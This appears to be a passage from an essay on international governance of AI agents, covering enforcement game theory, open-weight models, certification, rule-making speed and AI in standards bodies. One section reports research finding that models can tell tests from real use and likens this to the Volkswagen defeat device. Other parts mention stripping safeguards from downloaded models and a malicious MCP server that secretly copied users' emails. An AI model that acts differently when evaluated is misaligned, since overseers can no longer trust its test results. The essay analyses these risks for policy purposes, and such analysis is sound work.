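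Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, would keep internet governance's practice of involving every affected group. But in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, he argues that AI carries higher risks than the internet did and so has a greater need for binding rules. AI also acts with more autonomy, whereas an institution was always responsible for the internet's servers and registries. A company is responsible for most agents too, but it may not know what they are doing, as the Medicare break-in showed.

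### When keeping a promise pays

The example of two developers whose agents can hold one room or five shows how much enforcement a limit on room holds needs. If we treat their earlier rankings as payoffs per round, each developer gets 3 when both hold one room and 2 when both hold five. When only one holds five, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If they compete repeatedly, fear of retaliation may keep them from holding five.

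Suppose both developers promise to hold one room, and the other developer detects a breach with probability *p* in each round. Once he detects a breach, he holds five rooms forever, so both get 2 from then on. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 now.

A developer who always keeps the promise gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Let *V* be the value of breaking it. The developer gets 4 now. In the next round, he either faces retaliation, which is worth 2/(1 − *d*), or is still undetected and in the same position as before:

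*V* = 4 + *d*[*p* × 2/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*V*]

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = [4(1 − *d*) + 2*dp*] / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *dp*)]

Keeping the promise pays if 3/(1 − *d*) is at least as large as *V*. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *dp*) gives:

3(1 − *d* + *dp*) ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*dp*

This simplifies to *d* + *dp* ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. If some authority could expel the offender, leaving him with 0 in every later round, the same steps would give *d* ≥ 1/(1 + 3*p*).

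| Chance of detecting a breach in each round | Lowest *d* if the other developer retaliates | Lowest *d* if an authority expels the offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The table shows why a control point is so useful, and why detection still matters when there is one. For agents, the chance of detecting cheating and the weight developers give to later rounds are probably both low. When users start getting worse results, their developer cannot easily tell whether a rival is cheating. A developer who expects a competitor to overtake him next year, or who thinks an early lead will be permanent, will care less about later rounds.

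A shared message format needs none of this. A developer who abandons the format everyone else uses gets 0 immediately, so he keeps to it even if *d* is 0 and nobody is monitoring him.

In some ways, the model makes restraint look easier for the developers than it would be. With a dozen of them, going back to five rooms would punish the honest ones along with the cheat, and one false accusation would end the arrangement permanently. The model also assumes that both developers prefer mutual restraint. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes AI companies, publishers, infrastructure providers and regulators as having interests that are "not merely competitive but structurally opposed". If the developers do best when everyone holds five rooms, they won't stop, however patient they are.

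The best reply comes from the internet, where one constraint has held for decades without anyone enforcing it. In October 1986 the connection between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40 because computers kept resending lost data into a congested network. The engineer Van Jacobson's solution, congestion control, makes each computer send more slowly when data goes missing. A computer that ignored this rule could take more than its share of the network's capacity. Few did, because the rule came with the operating system and most users had neither the skill nor a strong reason to change it.

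The main agent developers could likewise build a limit on room holds into their products, and most users would never change it. But operating system makers had little to gain from cheating on congestion control, while a developer sells its agent on the results it gets. Even congestion control has come under pressure from companies that care about speed. Researchers found that a version Google introduced in 2016 took more than its share of a busy connection under some conditions.

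### Models that anyone can download

Cutting off service works only on people who need the service. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer cannot recall the copies or cut anyone off from the model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and train it further to remove its safeguards.

Mok warns against confusing open-weight models with open standards. For a rulebook, the two are nearly opposites, because an open standard helps different people's systems behave the same way, while an open-weight model lets each user change how the system behaves.

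Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year in late 2024 and by about three months on average in late 2025, though the two estimates used different measures. A rule that relied on the suppliers of closed models would therefore control a new ability for only a few months to a year before people could download something similar.

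For many rules, the gap between the strongest models and weaker ones does not matter. Finding an unknown flaw in a government portal may take one of the strongest models, but a weaker one can hold five hotel rooms in Lisbon.

Email is a hopeful precedent. Anyone can run a mail server, and no authority can switch one off, but most people read their mail through a few large providers that refuse messages from servers they distrust. Senders follow these providers' rules because they need to reach those inboxes. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required anyone who sends their users more than about 5,000 messages a day to prove which domain the mail comes from and to keep spam complaints low.

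The large hotel-booking sites could do the same and refuse agents whose operators do not identify themselves. An operator using a downloaded model would then need a credential like any other operator, and could lose it for holding too many rooms. This could work without any control over models. But it would not stop an agent that breaks into a site's systems, and it would favour large operators, as it has in email, where small server operators often complain that the big providers reject their mail.

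### Certifying behaviour

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, unlike message formats or aircraft parts. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. The models were better at this when the transcripts showed agents at work than when they showed ordinary chats. This makes a good test result weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it does not prove that models behave better during tests.

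In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Certificates for agents would also go out of date quickly. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server that let agents send email through a company called Postmark. It behaved properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. An inspector could have correctly approved any of those 15 versions.

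The models also change every few months. Bucknall and colleagues compare the tricks that fool agents with the scams that fool people. Defenders can learn people's weaknesses because they stay much the same, but an agent's weaknesses may shift with each update. An update can remove weaknesses as well as add them, but either way old test results no longer describe the new model.

These objections are strong if AI agents are certified like aircraft parts. But aviation also certifies pilots, whose behaviour nobody can derive from a specification. ICAO's standards require airlines to check their pilots' flying twice a year. Although pilots know when they are being examined, many airlines also analyse data recorded on ordinary flights. European regulators similarly added emissions tests on real roads after the Volkswagen scandal.

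A regulator could likewise test agents repeatedly and review records of their real use. It would have an advantage over an aviation authority, because millions of copies of an agent can share the same model and a single test covers all of them. But an undetected fault would also affect every copy at once.

A developer could also avoid the need to test the model by putting ordinary software between the agent and the hotels' websites. The software would count the rooms each user has on hold and refuse a second one. An inspector could check that counter as easily as a message format. This approach suits rules that a program can check by counting or looking something up. It is less useful for a rule against entering systems without permission, because applying that rule takes judgement, and it fails if the agent finds a way around the counter.

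### Months against years

Agents improve faster than any of the four bodies usually works. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities, published the best-known estimate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It gave agents tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took skilled people. The length of task that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months for the most recent models in the study.

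ICAO's aircraft-tracking standard took 56 months to apply. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it would double eight times in that period, from one hour to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Doubling every four months would give 14 doublings, but an extrapolation that long is worth very little. Completing half of a set of software tasks is also not the same as being able to do harm. But if a body began writing a rule for today's agents on ICAO's schedule, agents would probably be very different by the time the rule applied.

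People inside these bodies have raised concerns about speed. In March 2026 a representative of ICANN's business users told its board that abuse of domain names "occurs in hours or days, but ICANN policy develops in years". The policy process meant to deal with this abuse had begun a few months earlier and would not leave the GNSO until late 2027, according to a transcript from ICANN (2026). At the IETF's July meeting on agent protocols, a participant asked how quickly the organisation could change course if it chose the wrong framework, but minutes from the IETF record no answer.

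Writing a rule is often quicker than getting people to adopt it. The IETF standardised IPv6, a replacement for the internet's original addressing system, in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it serves only about half of internet users. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the answer to a domain name lookup is genuine, dates from 2005 and still has adoption rates below 10 percent. MCP, by contrast, reached tens of thousands of servers in 15 months, so agent developers clearly can adopt a standard quickly when it suits them.

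But some rules don't need updating as agents improve. The Chicago Convention's 1944 rule on pilotless aircraft is still useful for kinds of aircraft that did not exist then. Similarly, a rule against entering systems without permission would not need rewriting when agents got better at finding security flaws. Tests and numerical thresholds do go out of date, so a rulebook could leave those to a small technical committee and keep the rule itself short.

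ICAO and ICANN can also act quickly when governments want them to. ICAO's Council adopted a standard for reinforced cockpit doors in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and airlines had to fit the doors to large passenger aircraft by November 2003. ICANN's board adopted its temporary terms on registration data similarly quickly. Both bodies had an obvious solution to adopt. After a serious incident with an AI agent, governments would probably be just as willing to act, but they might not have a tested rule to adopt.

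### A few companies and two states

The most capable AI comes from a few companies, mostly in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of the largest AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. The share owned by companies, rather than governments or universities, had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent. The sample covers only part of the world's AI computing, but no plausible correction for the missing clusters would make the distribution even.

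Mok thinks this gives AI governance a worse start than internet governance had. He says American policy helps companies capture the government, while Chinese policy lets the government capture companies, and neither leaves a role for the public.

An essay on CircleID predicts that AI companies will bypass ICANN and the IETF by moving their traffic onto private networks with their own addressing systems. It projects that agents will soon produce more than 80 percent of internet traffic, without giving a source. Large companies do own more and more undersea cables. But an agent booking a room in Lisbon still has to reach the hotel's public website, and the hotel will not move to a private network for the agent.

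The same concentration could make agreement easier. Two developers can watch each other much more closely than 200 can, and each has more to lose if their arrangement collapses. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in 1972 although they trusted each other very little. Each could count the other's launch silos from satellites, so *p* in the model was high. Both governments also expected to be rivals for a long time, so *d* was high as well.

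Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what an agent does inside one. Concentration brings the right parties into negotiations, but the two governments can't check on each other until they accept some form of inspection.

An agreement among a few companies can also harm everyone else. Competition authorities are rightly suspicious of agreements between rivals, and companies that agree to restrain their agents might set terms that keep smaller developers out.

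The worries that too few people control AI and that nobody controls open-weight models are compatible because they apply to different agents. An agreement among a few companies and two governments could cover the agents most able to break into a government portal, at least until open models caught up. It would do little about the many agents, good enough to book hotels, that run on models people have already downloaded.

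### Agents in the meeting room

ICANN and the IETF are also dealing with agents as participants, which is a problem that neither had when it wrote its procedures.

In March 2026 Michael Palage, a consultant with hearing loss and a longtime ICANN participant, objected to ICANN's ban on AI agents in online meetings. In *Request for Reasonable Accommodations Under the ADA* (Palage, 2026), he cited the Americans with Disabilities Act and asked ICANN to let any participant with a disability use an agent. He also asked for a copy of the policy behind the ban.

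ICANN's ban on AI agents in its meetings was an administrative practice, according to a letter from its general counsel, John Jeffrey, that ICANN (2026) published in May. The staff who host the meetings had adopted it after participants complained about automated tools. ICANN had not put the ban on its website, and neither the community nor the board had formally discussed it. Jeffrey justified it on the grounds that other participants might not know whom they were dealing with, who would answer for what an agent contributed, or where its recordings would go. He had no objection to tools that only help a person take part, and asked Palage what he needed an agent to do.

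Someone had to decide what to do when the first agents appeared, and a working group would have taken years. But it is awkward that an organisation whose authority rests on open policy-making set its own rule on agents without an open process.

The ban covers live meetings but not written comments. Kevin Murphy, a journalist who covers the domain name industry, thinks AI has been writing many of the responses to ICANN's public consultations for a couple of years. He suspects some participants submit them to qualify for travel funding (Murphy, 2026, *Agentic AI has ICANN in a pickle*). This is his impression, and he has no count.

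The IETF has no ban, and its openness makes it more exposed. Nottingham's slides for its July meeting, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, reported that AI-generated drafts were flooding some groups and that bots appeared to be taking part with little or no supervision. Writing a draft used to take enough effort to show that its author was serious. It no longer does, and Nottingham warned that the IETF's openness "may be a vulnerability". He also sees benefits, such as translation and help in catching up on long discussions, and has written software for this.

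Rough consensus should resist a flood of automated support, because under Resnick's rules, a chair is supposed to ignore how many people agree. It is much more vulnerable to a flood of objections, because someone has to answer each one and an agent can write them far faster than engineers can reply. A chair could dismiss repeated or empty objections, but would first have to read them. The ITU doesn't have this problem because only accredited delegations can speak for a state, but that rule also excludes the hotel's owner.

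Stephen Farrell and Chong Feng began on opposite sides of an IETF mailing-list argument about AI-written messages. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, forms his own view and then has an AI model write it in English. Farrell sees little point in answering messages that may not reflect what any person thinks, and compares them to spam. In *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026), they agree that people should work out their position before using AI and be open about how they used it. They still disagree about whether it would be good or bad if readers could no longer recognise AI-written messages. Their firmest recommendation is that the IETF write guidelines, because without them people may stop trusting its email discussions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had already published a note in March on where such tools help and where they cause problems, *Use of Large Language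 Models in Standards Work* (2026).

*The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how opinion among people in standards work shifted over 18 months to two years. They started with a strong presumption against AI-written text, then decided that it might be impossible to prevent, and some now suggest that careful use brings a net benefit.

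The IETF already relies on an AI agent for some of its records. Orie Steele, who co-chaired the July meeting on agent protocols, compiled the draft minutes with Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic. The draft discloses this and leaves the chairs responsible for the final text. Anthropic also designed MCP, and participants at the meeting disagreed about whether the IETF should build a new layer underneath it. Nothing in the draft suggests the agent favoured either side. But people who missed the meeting will learn from these minutes which objections were raised, and the group can easily leave an objection unanswered if the minutes omit it.
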